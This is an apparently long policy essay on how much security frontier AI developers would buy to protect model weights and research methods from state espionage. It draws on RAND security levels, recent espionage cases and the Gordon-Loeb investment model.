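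Network security does not protect against hidden microphones. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which the Americans did not find until 1952. In 2004, Australian intelligence officers posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and bugged the cabinet room during negotiations over an oil treaty. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include both cases because a stolen conversation can contain a whole algorithmic secret, though never a set of weights. Ordinary office security, with badges and a reception desk, is meant to stop burglars and curious visitors, but the people who brought in these devices had a plausible reason to be there.

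OpenAI found a recorder in one of its conference rooms on 30 September 2026. Executives often discussed confidential research and strategy there, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, and the criminal complaint does not explain what he wanted the recordings for (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026).

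Prosecutors later told the court that Alfozan had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). That allegation doesn't establish that a state directed him, and he has not been convicted of anything. Software that watches for large file transfers would probably not have detected the recorder, whoever was behind it. OpenAI found it because a specialist team searched the room.

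### Secrecy and the courts

A company often learns of a theft from what the thief does next. An extortionist has to get in touch to be paid. A competitor that uses a stolen method may release a product that improves suspiciously fast, and the owner can then sue and demand to see the competitor's records. A state that uses stolen secrets inside its own intelligence services gives no such sign. Even if the developer has trained its model to respond to a secret phrase, it can't use the phrase to identify a stolen copy that it can't reach.

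The company then keeps whatever weakness let the thief in. It also can't learn from experience how much state theft costs it, so its managers may see no known losses on record and conclude that they have spent enough on security. They could be right, but the record would look the same if a foreign service had been copying files for years.

Lawsuits and prosecution deter competitors because competitors have money to lose and executives who could go to prison. Foreign intelligence officers who work from their own country risk very little. An indictment may stop them from travelling to some countries, but their employer will protect them and can give the work to someone else. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).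 If they are right, the chance of being caught is also too low to deter a state much.

Courts can punish the people a state recruits inside a company. A jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, one of the two Twitter employees, in August 2022. Convictions like this may deter other employees, but the state loses only one source.

Even a suspect on US soil may be able to leave before trial. The charge against Alfozan carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought the tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son flew to Saudi Arabia in October (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). A judge first refused Alfozan bail because he might flee. By 25 November he was free on bond, and his lawyer said he looked forward to defending the case (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

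### Which attacks the experts thought feasible

The RAND study of algorithmic secrets is the most systematic attempt so far to work out which attacks each class of attacker could carry out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely in their own time, and interviewed eight experts at more length. The researchers listed 44 attack routes in nine categories, taking 38 from RAND's 2024 study of model weights and adding six. The new routes, which include drawing secrets out of employees in conversation and obtaining them from former employees, matter mainly for methods.

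For each route, the experts answered yes or no to whether an attacker in each class from OC1 to OC5 could feasibly use it. The researchers combined these answers into scores from 1 to 5, compared the scores with the experts' views of how well various measures would work, and used the gaps to adjust the five insight security levels.

The workshop participants worried most about human intelligence, meaning attacks that work through people. Only three of the 20 experts specialised in it, so the result doesn't simply reflect a panel dominated by such specialists. But a panel with so few of them may be a poor judge of how often states succeed in placing or coercing employees. The scores are opinions about what is possible, and nobody can check them against a count of real thefts.

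The participants also worried a great deal about employees who give secrets away by accident, in conference talks or casual conversation. An amateur can exploit such leaks as well as a state can, and the experts rated human intelligence and other personnel risks as highly feasible for every class of attacker. So people are probably the weakest part of a company's defences against anyone. States have the advantage in planned operations that combine a recruited employee with technical tools and years of preparation.

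Even OC1, the hobbyist with $1,000, had several other routes open, including passwords and access keys that staff had left exposed, badly configured systems, and tricking employees into helping. Such attacks exploit the company's mistakes and take little skill. RAND's 2024 study found that more than 11 percent of reported US data breaches involved organisations accidentally disclosing the data themselves.

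Basic security therefore matters against states too. An intelligence service has no reason to use a valuable zero-day on a company that leaves its research notes on an open server. If the company fixes such mistakes, the service must use people or tools it would rather save, and runs a greater risk of discovery. The company also has a commercial reason to fix them, because competitors and criminals can exploit them too.

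The experts disagreed about more advanced physical protection, such as soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that it was necessary or worth the money, while most from intelligence agencies thought it essential against states. Intelligence veterans have probably seen more of these attacks, though they may also be used to employers that don't need to make a profit. On measures that slow research, supporters and critics mostly agreed that strong security would be disruptive and that states were a danger. They differed over whether a particular company's secrets were worth the disruption.

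### Can a company keep out a determined state?

Some security practitioners think no company can protect its secrets from a leading state that badly wants them. Brundage half-jokingly calls these practitioners "security doomers" but takes their reasons seriously. An attacker has many possible ways in and needs only one to work. AI companies use hardware and code from so many sources that they have trouble even listing what they need to protect.

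Attackers have succeeded against much better guarded targets. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government's personnel office. Israel and the United States sabotaged equipment at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which Iran had taken serious steps to protect. Brundage notes that this attack, known as Stuxnet, reportedly cost about $1 billion, the top of RAND's budget range for OC5.

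The Cipher Brief argues that companies also lack the authority and tools that governments have to defend themselves against foreign states. For instance, a government can use its spies to learn that a rival service has chosen a target, while a company may never find out that it is a target unless someone tells it.

Some pessimists add that a model in daily use has to run on computers that serve customers, so nobody can lock it away like a document in a safe. They think protection strong enough to stop an intelligence service's top-priority operation would also stop the company from working. They expect managers to refuse it, adopt something weaker and persuade themselves that it is just as good.

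Brundage agrees that companies cannot protect everything, and he doesn't think their current efforts would stop a sophisticated state. But he argues that they could protect the weights of their most capable models if governments and the rest of the industry shared the work. His plan relies on the weights being a very large file and on customers and most researchers needing only the model's answers. A data centre could therefore let answers out through a few closely watched channels while making it very hard to send out the weights.

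The size of the file can make a slow theft nearly useless. Suppose a model's weights take up 4 terabytes and the data centre's controls would let a thief smuggle out 10 gigabytes a day unnoticed. Copying them would take 400 days, by which time the developer would probably have replaced the model, though a patient state might still want a version more than a year old. Limiting outgoing data does nothing against someone who carries storage devices out of the building, so Brundage's plan also includes armed guards and a rule that several people must watch anyone who goes near the chips.

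Brundage offers two precedents to show that strong security can coexist with regular use. Nuclear weapons must always be ready, yet nobody has stolen one and used it on an American city. A few organisations keep the secret keys that let browsers confirm that websites are genuine. Billions of people depend on those keys every day without needing to see them, much as customers can use a model without holding its weights.

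The nuclear precedent supports the commercial motive less well than it supports Brundage's own argument. Governments spent billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years on that security without expecting a profit. The keys are a better comparison because private companies guard many of them, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention break-ins at two companies that issue website certificates, Comodo and DigiNotar. A key is also small enough to stay inside one specialised device, while a large model has to run on many chips at once. Brundage acknowledges that, when he wrote, the technology for keeping data encrypted while chips work on it could not yet handle full-size models.

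The two sides disagree partly about what would count as success. The pessimists ask whether a company could hold out for years against one of the handful of operations that a top state cares about most. Brundage wants to make stealing weights cost much more than training an equivalent model. That would deter a state that could train one itself, but it would do less to deter a state that has enough chips to run a stolen model but not to train one, because it could not soon train its own at any price it could afford. For such a state, I side with the pessimists about a company acting alone, but not about whether the problem can be solved with government help.

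Neither side is optimistic about protecting algorithmic secrets. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of them would cost too much, because they are easy to remember and pass on. This is a problem for the commercial argument, since a company has a stronger business reason to protect its methods from foreign states than to protect its weights from them.

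## What each level of protection costs in money and research speed

Protecting algorithmic secrets and model weights from ordinary hackers costs fairly little, whatever it would cost to keep the secrets from a foreign state. A company can reach the lower security levels with products that any large business buys. To reach the upper levels, it also has to give up ways of working that its researchers value, and that loss is much harder to put in dollars.

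### Levels 1 and 2

A company gets much of SL1 by using modern software and a large cloud provider. It encrypts its weights, limits and logs access to them, requires a second proof of identity at login, and installs software updates within about two weeks. The security team may be one person. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add only a few measures for algorithmic secrets at ISL1, such as software that monitors important machines for signs of intrusion.

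At SL2, the weights stay on servers, never on laptops. Staff who work with them log in with a physical security key, an outside firm tests the defences by trying to break in, and qualified people are on call around the clock. For algorithmic secrets, ISL2 adds central management of staff phones, staff exit procedures, and an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it.

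Almost any business with confidential customer data would want most of these measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that they add minimal burden to daily work and that many developers have probably adopted them already. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 largely agreed on what belongs at SL1 and SL2, so the low cost is one of the safer judgements in this area. But SL2 does not cover insiders such as Ding, the Google engineer who copied files for a year, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

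### Level 3

RAND designed SL3 to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, so the company can no longer rely on trusting its staff. Nobody, however senior, may simply open the weights file. Most staff send the model text and get answers back, as customers do. A researcher who needs more can run code on a server that returns only a limited amount of data, such as 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, stealing a 4-terabyte model would take more than 300 years. Anyone who needs unrestricted access works on a computer with no network connection, in a room where nobody may carry storage devices in or out. RAND would let up to 100 people use the limited server, 50 use the isolated room, and 20 make copies of the weights.

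These limits are an obstacle for researchers who study the model's internals, though they cause little trouble for someone who only wants answers from it. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for this kind of research breaks the rules because it reads the full weights. The company would have to rewrite the software or send its researchers to the isolated room.

SL3 also slows some decisions. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and sensitive actions must wait for a security review, which RAND says may cause a significant delay. Every employee goes through a background check, and those with access to the weights also have extensive screening every six months.

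To protect algorithmic secrets, the company labels documents by sensitivity and divides research into compartments, each with a list of approved people. It monitors staff for unusual behaviour, bans personal devices and USB drives from AI research, and restricts copying text and taking screenshots. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these constraints to be noticeable but no worse than what security-conscious defence contractors already accept.

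The security staff are affordable. RAND recommends a team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of all employees, whichever is larger, so a company with 5,000 employees would need 250. At an assumed, generous cost of $500,000 per person, the team would cost $125 million a year, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

A profit-seeking company has reason to want most of SL3, because criminals, spies working for competitors and disgruntled employees can all cost it money directly. It may still resist particular restrictions. RAND's experts disagreed most sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the company cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

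### What changes at level 4

At SL4, RAND no longer trusts general-purpose hardware or software makers' assurances at the most critical points. The company must keep its weights on physically separate machines, put simple, specialised hardware on every connection to the outside, and run only applications that have passed a thorough security review. Popular machine learning platforms would probably fail this review because they depend on so much other code, and RAND says securing or replacing them would take a very significant effort. It also suspects standard cloud services cannot meet the requirements for storing weights.

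The security team grows to at least about 100 people. A company with over 2,000 employees already needs a larger team than that under SL3's 5 percent rule, so for such a company the main changes are who is on the team and how much power they have. At least ten members need hands-on experience with state-level hackers. The team can also veto decisions about products and the working environment, even commercially important ones. Few chief executives would give a security department that power just to keep out criminals.

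One SL4 measure could limit sales directly. RAND suggests a physical cap on all data leaving each protected set of machines, for example 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For a 4-terabyte model, that is 200 gigabytes. A token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step, takes up roughly four bytes in English text, so the cap would allow about 50 billion tokens a year. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, that would bring in $500,000. Compression would raise this a few times over, but a company with billions of dollars in sales would still need thousands of protected sets of machines, each with its own copy of the weights to guard.

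RAND says the right threshold needs more research, and its experts disagreed heatedly about limits on output. Some thought a company could impose them without much effect on legitimate use, while others thought they would do severe harm and would not work. For a popular commercial product, the arithmetic supports the critics on the harm to legitimate use, at least if the cap is anywhere near 5 percent. The supporters have a better case for a model that the company uses only for its own research, because most of the output can stay inside the protected machines.

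The equivalent measures for algorithmic secrets affect people more than machines. At ISL4, researchers work in shielded, soundproofed rooms without wireless internet, and at least two people must be present when anyone accesses the most sensitive material. Researchers may work remotely only from approved fixed locations. The company restricts their foreign travel, reviews their publications, sets rules for their social media, and requires them to report certain relationships. It also makes them take holidays, partly because others may notice irregularities while the usual person is away.

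Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL4 and ISL5 to reshape how an organisation works. Up to ISL3, a company mostly has to pay for staff and tools and accept some inconvenience. At ISL4 it also accepts limits on what it can sell, which software it can use and how its researchers live. Some researchers would probably leave for a competitor that let them travel and publish, and staff are harder for a frontier developer to replace than model weights.

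The division between SL3 and SL4 is not perfectly sharp, since some researchers would already find SL3 disruptive and a company might want parts of SL4 for its own reasons. For example, confidential computing, which protects data inside the chip during processing, can hide the weights from thieves. It can also hide customers' data from the developer, and a customer such as a bank might pay extra for that privacy.

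It is also unclear how much of SL4 a company would need to stop spies. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures were enough against every class of attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. If the first group is right, much of the extra cost of SL4 is wasted, but most of the reasons states get past ordinary defences suggest that this group is wrong.

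### Why methods are harder to protect than a file

A company can protect its model weights with strict rules and still let most of its staff work normally, because only a few people need access to the file. Knowledge of its methods is harder to restrict, because researchers need it to do their jobs and keep it when they leave the office.

Limiting how much data can leave a server protects model weights but does almost nothing to protect research methods. A page of notes takes up about 4 kilobytes, a billionth of the size of a 4-terabyte model. RAND gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example of a limit for a server that holds weights. At that rate, stealing the model would take far too long, but a thief could send out 100 pages of notes every hour. The thief may need only one of those pages, or a colleague's spoken explanation of it.

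To protect its methods, a company has to control conversations, documents and travel. The main tool is compartments, which limit how much any one person can give away, so even a spy on the staff should learn only one compartment's secrets. But AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from areas that compartments are meant to keep apart. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, so a researcher who improves training might never learn that a colleague has solved a related problem.

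AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, a supplement to a widely read scenario of AI development, gives the two assets separate security levels, as RAND does. A company can avoid some of the cost by choosing a lower level for its methods, but it has a stronger business reason to keep its methods from foreign states than to keep the other asset from them.

### Level 5

In 2024 RAND stated that SL5 was "currently not possible", partly because some of the equipment needed did not exist. Under RAND's SL5 benchmark, weights stay on a completely isolated network, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave it each month. At that rate, copying a 4-terabyte model would take more than six years. Armed guards protect the site, senior officials have bodyguards, and nobody works on the system alone. If something breaks, staff may not relax the rules to restore service.

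ISL5 adds a ban on researchers working from home on the most sensitive methods, and its benchmark includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. The company also buys equipment for different compartments from separate suppliers, so that a state that has tampered with one supply chain does not get into every compartment.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan so far. It is a first draft by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from frontier developers, and it concentrates on measures that a company has to start years in advance. All protected work would take place in windowless, shielded areas based on US government rules for handling intelligence material. Everyone would enter through a pair of interlocking doors and leave wireless devices, cameras and microphones outside.

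Smaller "weight enclaves" inside this network hold the most sensitive models. Programmers cannot write and try out code there interactively, and must test it and sign it cryptographically before it runs. Each enclave sits in one building, and any transfer too large for its restricted connection must travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training a model across several distant data centres infeasible. A company that had planned to combine its sites for a large training run would have to change the plan or build a bigger site.

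The most expensive rule may be the ban on connections to outside networks. A company cannot sell a model over the internet while it keeps every copy on a network with no internet connection. It could still sell less capable models kept outside the protected network, but it would earn nothing directly from its best one. A possible workaround in RAND's benchmark is a sealed device that holds the weights and can only answer requests or make limited adjustments to the model. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and a large model would need many of them working together.

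Thiergart and colleagues argue that a developer whose AI is close to doing all of its AI research would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. If so, isolation would cost much less than it seems to today. Under the draft, AI models could also run experiments on other machines inside the protected network, so not every experiment would have to pass the enclave's strict checks. But the company would still have to pay for its computers, and in 2026 that money comes largely from customers and investors, so a developer would need to be very confident in its upcoming research to withdraw its best model from sale.

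### The published estimates

The largest sum comes from *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* by Sella Nevo, who worked on both RAND studies. The paper proposes that the US government lead the construction of full-scale SL5 facilities, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the facilities and operate them through public-private partnerships.

Nevo does not show how the figure was calculated or separate the cost of security from the cost of the data centre. A company that wants a huge data centre anyway should count only the extra cost of guards, shielding, special equipment and delays. If these added a fifth to the cost of a hypothetical $30 billion project, security would cost $6 billion. Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand, could pay either sum, but its shareholders would view the two very differently.

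Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, said in a conference talk, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), that compartments as strict as those in typical US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She also doubted that leading engineers would agree to move to data centres in the desert. She gave no percentage for the lost productivity. Her group wants companies to adopt SL5, so she has no obvious reason to exaggerate its drawbacks.

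| Source | What it covers | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Size of the security team | SL3: two dozen people or 5 percent of staff, whichever is larger; SL4: about 100 or more | Judgement after interviews with experts |
| RAND | Security budget at SL4 | A "nonnegligible portion" of the annual budget | Judgement after interviews with experts |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Burden on daily work | Minimal at ISL1 and ISL2, noticeable at ISL3, likely to reshape the organisation at ISL4 and ISL5 | Judgement informed by 20 experts |
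| Thiergart | Productivity lost to government-style compartments | "Prohibitive" | Stated in a talk, without a calculation |
| Nevo | Building full-scale SL5 facilities | Tens of billions of dollars | No calculation given |
| Nevo | National programme to make SL5 possible | Two to three years | Proposed schedule |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Time needed to reach SL5 | Ability to do so by 2028 or 2029, then up to six months to put it into effect | The task force's goal |

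These estimates are a weak basis for a budget. The staffing figures are concrete, but salaries are probably a small part of the cost at SL4. The only large sum is for SL5, and it has no breakdown. The dates are goals, and a group that wants quick action has reason to set ambitious ones. Lost research time may well be the largest burden at SL4, but the table describes it only in words, so a finance director could not tell whether research would slow by 5 percent or by 50.

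The six months in the last row also exclude most of the work. A company can switch to SL5 that quickly only if it has already built the facilities, trained the people and obtained suitable chips. It would have to pay for all of this years in advance, without knowing whether it would ever need it.

### How a delay turns into lost money

Suppose a developer's new model will bring in $1 billion a month more than its old one until a competitor matches it, and the competitor is three months behind. If the developer releases the model on time, it earns an extra $3 billion. If security work delays the release by a month and the competitor keeps to its own schedule, the developer earns an extra $2 billion. The delay costs $1 billion, on top of the price of the security work.

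The developer could try to make up the lost time by buying more computing power. At the rates AI methods have been improving, a month's lead in methods is worth about 10 to 16 percent more computing. A company that spends $10 billion a year on research computing would need to spend roughly another $1 billion to $1.6 billion a year to offset being a month behind.

A permanent slowdown is worse than a single delay because the lost time accumulates. A company that does research 10 percent more slowly falls behind its old schedule by about 1.2 months a year. If its competitors don't slow down, a three-month lead is gone in two and a half years. With a 20 percent slowdown, it is gone in 15 months. The loss may never appear as an expense. The company would notice that its competitors had caught up, but might not know how much of that was due to security.

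The example probably overstates the loss in one way, because customers don't all leave on the day a competitor catches up. It may also understate the loss, because companies use their newest models to help build the next ones, so one late model can delay its successor.

The loss is smaller if competitors slow down too. If every leading company lost a month, each would keep its place, and the main commercial cost would be a month's delay in revenue from their new models.

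### What a company cannot buy alone

A company can hire guards, build shielded rooms and install interlocking doors without government help or approval. RAND's SL5 benchmark does not require official accreditation of the site, and the draft standard lets the company's own chief security officer approve it. Managing without government help is harder for personnel and some kinds of equipment.

The draft standard requires a private company to ask job candidates to fill in a form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. But the company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use, and it has no access to what intelligence agencies know about a candidate. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5. They suggest that companies may need classified government contracts, arrangements for sharing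 information, or new laws. Nevo adds that stricter screening may require exceptions to employment law, for which the rules on nuclear power offer a precedent.

Government clearances in their current form would not solve the problem. Staff who are not US citizens are one obstacle, and Thiergart said in her talk that the process is also too slow for AI companies. A company that waited for clearances could lose months of work from the people it needs most.

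The US government also controls access to some of the best equipment. Only government bodies and their contractors can get the network encryption devices that the National Security Agency certifies to its highest standard. A trusted-supplier programme for chips is closed to private companies without government contracts. Nevo says the government has held back some technology for protecting hardware against tampering because it considers it sensitive.

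A company can hire skilled people to test its systems by attacking them, but they cannot fully imitate a foreign intelligence service. Nevo wants US intelligence and military cyber units to run such tests with their own tools, including zero-days. Warnings based on spying abroad also have to come from a government.

Some gaps would remain even with full government support. Current AI chips lack protections that the draft standard requires, and their makers generally don't promise that existing protections will withstand a physical attack. Chip makers need years to add such features and must do so before finalising a design, so a developer has to persuade them long before it places an order. The standard also requires companies to screen all incoming data for material designed to corrupt or manipulate their models, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably against a skilled attacker.

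Thiergart said that SL5 requires industry and government to work together, unlike SL4 and below. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies would probably need to explore partnerships with the national security community from ISL4 onwards. The difference may come from what each set of levels is meant to protect. A company that wants to keep its methods from a foreign state depends heavily on knowing whom it has hired, and private background checks may not reveal this.

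## How much security a profit-seeking company would buy

A company has to set a security budget even when nobody can say exactly what the upper levels of security would cost. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents a simple model of how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. The firm should keep spending until one more dollar of security reduces its expected private loss by exactly one dollar. The total at that point is its privately optimal spending.

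The model is a good test of the commercial argument because the company in it has no motive except profit. But nobody has published the figures a frontier developer would need to apply the model, so all the numbers in these examples are illustrative.

### The model

The company decides how much money, *z*, to spend on security beyond what it already has in place. An attack has a chance *v* of succeeding if the company spends nothing more, and a lower chance, *S*(*z*, *v*), if it spends *z*. A successful attack costs the company *L*, its private loss. Gordon and Loeb also multiply this loss by the chance that an attack occurs, but a frontier developer can assume it will be attacked.

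Without extra spending, the company expects to lose *vL*. With it, the company expects to lose *S*(*z*, *v*)*L* and also pays *z*. Its net gain is therefore

[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

Gordon and Loeb assume that every dollar reduces the risk, but by less than the dollar before. The net gain then rises with spending up to some point and falls after it. At the peak, the last dollar just pays for itself:

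−*S*ᶻ(*z*\*, *v*)*L* = 1

Here *S*ᶻ is the change in the chance of a breach for each extra dollar, and *z*\* is the best amount to spend. If even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the company spends nothing.

To get an actual sum, the company needs a formula for *S*. Gordon and Loeb tried two kinds. The simplest version of the first is *S* = *v*/(*αz* + 1), where *α* measures how effective the money is. The condition above then becomes *αvL*/(*αz* + 1)² = 1, which gives

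*z*\* = (√(*αvL*) − 1)/*α*

Suppose an attack on a developer has a 50 percent chance of success, a theft would cost the company $10 billion, and *α* is 0.01 per $1 million. The first $100 million of spending halves the risk. Halving it again takes another $200 million, and halving it a third time takes another $400 million. The best amount to spend is (√50 − 1)/0.01, or about $607 million, which leaves a risk of 7.1 percent.

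The last column of the table adds an external loss of $90 billion, bringing the total cost of a theft, including the company's own loss, to $100 billion.

| Spending | Chance of theft | Spending plus expected private loss | Spending plus expected total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | $5.00 billion | $50.0 billion |
| $100 million | 25% | $2.60 billion | $25.1 billion |
| $300 million | 12.5% | $1.55 billion | $12.8 billion |
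| $607 million | 7.1% | $1.31 billion | $7.7 billion |
| $1 billion | 4.5% | $1.45 billion | $5.5 billion |
| $2.1 billion | 2.2% | $2.36 billion | $4.4 billion |

Spending $607 million on security is best for the company, while spending about $2.1 billion is best for society as a whole. Once the company has spent $607 million, another dollar would save society ten dollars but save the company only one, so the company has no commercial reason to spend it.

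With this formula, the remaining risk is inversely proportional to the square root of the loss. If the total loss is ten times the private loss, the company leaves about three times as much risk as society would choose, and if it is 51 times, about seven times as much.

The result also depends on how the loss is measured. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later guide to the model, treats the value of the information as the potential loss from a breach. This doesn't work for model weights, which the owner still has after a theft. If weights worth $10 billion to a developer lost only a tenth of that value in a theft, *L* would be $1 billion. The developer would then spend about $124 million and accept a 22 percent chance of theft. A policymaker who hears that the weights are worth $10 billion could expect several times as much protection as the company would buy.

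### An attacker who almost always wins

The second formula is *S* = *v*^(*αz*+1). With the same *α*, each additional $100 million multiplies the remaining risk by *v*. An attack that starts with a 50 percent chance of success is easy to defend against because every $100 million halves the risk. A company facing a private loss of $10 billion spends about $510 million and reduces the risk to 1.4 percent.

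But if an attack starts with a 99 percent chance of success, each $100 million spent on security multiplies the risk by only 0.99. The first $100 million therefore reduces the risk from 99 percent to about 98 percent, which saves the company an expected $99 million. The company would lose $1 million on that purchase and more on each later one, so it spends nothing.

| Starting chance of theft | Privately optimal spending | Remaining chance of theft |
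|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.5 billion | 1.4% |
| 90% | $2.1 billion | 9.5% |
| 95% | $3.1 billion | 19% |
| 98% | $3.4 billion | 49% |
| 99% | Nothing | 99% |

Spending rises with the threat over most of the range, then collapses within about one percentage point. Where it collapses depends on how much the company stands to lose. In Gordon and Loeb's example, where the loss is $400,000, the firm stops spending on security once attacks succeed more than about 70 percent of the time. If the developer's private loss were $1 billion instead of $10 billion, it would stop at about 89 percent.

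An intelligence service is the attacker most likely to combine a high chance of success with a small loss to the company itself, so it is the one a company is most likely to give up defending against. A company may understand the threat well and still conclude that the money would be wasted.

The best amount to spend on security changes if the calculation includes everyone's losses. For a total loss of $100 billion and a starting risk of 99 percent, it is about $23 billion, which would reduce the risk to about 10 percent. The company would still spend nothing, because it counts only its own losses.

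This collapse doesn't happen with the first formula, where a higher starting risk always justifies at least as much spending. Which formula is more accurate depends on whether spending still reduces the risk from a very strong attacker. Gordon and Loeb give a firm's plan to sell one of its divisions as an example of information that isn't worth defending. So many people may know about the plan that even mild protection would require monitoring all the firm's employees and business contacts.

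### The 37 percent ceiling

Gordon and Loeb are best known for a limit on optimal spending. For both kinds of formula, they proved that the company should never spend more than *vL*/*e* (where *e* is about 2.718), or about 37 percent of the loss it would expect without extra security.

In the second formula, spending reduces the risk at the rate *k* = −*α* ln *v*, so the best amount to spend is ln(*kvL*)/*k*. As a fraction of the expected loss *vL*, this is ln(*y*)/*y*, where *y* = *kvL*. The limit is the largest value of this fraction, 1/*e*, which occurs when *y* = *e*.

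Most companies in the model should spend much less than the limit of 37 percent of the expected loss. Under the simple version of the first formula, the share is never more than 25 percent. The developer that spends $607 million to avoid an expected loss of $5 billion spends only 12 percent. The theorem gives a maximum, not a recommended amount, so a security chief who cited it to request the full 37 percent would be misreading it.

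Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every formula that meets their assumptions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* shows that it doesn't, with formulas that meet all the assumptions but justify spending close to 50 percent of the expected loss. Without one technical condition about smoothness, that share can get arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

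In Willemson's examples, a company can remove a threat almost completely for a known price. Suppose that the expected loss is $5 billion, complete protection costs $4.9 billion, and every dollar spent on it is equally effective. The company should then buy complete protection, because each dollar reduces the expected loss by slightly more than a dollar. Some computer security is a little like this. For example, disconnecting a network from the outside prevents a whole class of attacks, although it leaves others possible.

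Two mathematicians later proved independently that the ceiling does hold under a broader condition, as *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) explains. It holds for every log-convex formula, meaning any formula in which each new dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

AI security probably breaks this condition in places. Shielding a room, banning storage devices and closing off the network each do little good while a spy can still get data out another way, so the last measure adopted may remove far more of the remaining risk than the first two did. Ebel and Mitra mention earlier work in which returns to security first rise and then fall, and optimal spending can also exceed 37 percent in that case. The 37 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what a developer should pay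 for SL4 or SL5.

### Security that comes in steps

Gordon and Loeb assumed that a company can buy security in small amounts. They knew that real investments often come in large pieces, but thought a smooth curve was a reasonable first approximation, partly because a company can spread the payments and sell equipment it no longer wants. Their ceiling depends on there being no large fixed cost at the start. RAND's upper levels are better treated as separate purchases. The company should move up a level if the fall in the chance of theft, multiplied by the private loss, exceeds the price of doing so.

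Suppose reaching SL3 costs $0.3 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft by criminals from 30 percent to 5 percent. If such a theft would cost the company $10 billion, SL3 would prevent an expected $2.5 billion in losses a year, more than eight times what it costs. The company would break even if a theft cost it only $1.2 billion, so buying SL3 could be the right decision even if the company had greatly overestimated its losses.

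Suppose the next step costs $3 billion a year and cuts the chance of theft by a state from 60 percent to 15 percent. The expected saving is 45 percent of the company's private loss from a theft, so the step pays for itself only if that loss exceeds about $6.7 billion ($3 billion divided by 0.45). A developer might expect to lose that much if it thought the state would hand its methods to a strong foreign competitor.

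But if the state wants the model for its own intelligence services, the company may lose much less. Suppose the company would lose $1 billion and other people would lose $50 billion. The step would save the company only $0.45 billion, so the company would turn it down. But it would save the company and everyone else about $23 billion in total, so it would be well worth its price to society as a whole.

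Protection against states also keeps out more criminals, which adds a little to its commercial value. If the second step also cut the risk of criminal theft from 5 percent to 1 percent, it would save the company another $0.4 billion. The total saving of $0.85 billion would still be less than a third of the price.

Better technology wouldn't necessarily make the purchase worthwhile either. At a 60 percent risk and a private loss of $1 billion, the company expects to lose $0.6 billion to states. Even a perfect defence would save it at most that amount, plus whatever it saved by preventing losses to criminals.

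In the smooth model, a company that has little to lose from spies still buys some protection against them. When protection comes in large steps, the same company may buy no extra protection against states, because it can't buy a tenth of an isolated data centre.

A company also has to decide when to buy security. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the model to several periods and allows sudden changes in the chance of a breach. In this version, an expected shift in technology can lower the best amount to invest. A developer that expects chip makers to offer much better protection in two years has a reason to put off buying an expensive substitute, even though its current AI models are exposed in the meantime.

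### Losses that fall on other people

In 2015, Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended their model to include external losses. They found that socially optimal spending is at most about 37 percent of the expected total loss, private and external combined. In the example with a 50 percent risk, including the external loss raises this ceiling from $1.8 billion to $18 billion. The optimal amount under the first formula rises much less, from $607 million to $2.1 billion, so the increase in the ceiling greatly overstates how much more society would want the company to spend.

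The US government's Council of Economic Advisers accepted the basic argument in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), writing that externalities from cyber theft "may lead to rational underinvestment" by companies. If the underinvestment is rational, better information about the threat would not by itself solve the problem. In *The Potential for Underinvestment in Internet Security*, Garcia and Horowitz (2006) also found that underinvestment was likely, using a different model of what motivates companies to protect the internet from a long outage.

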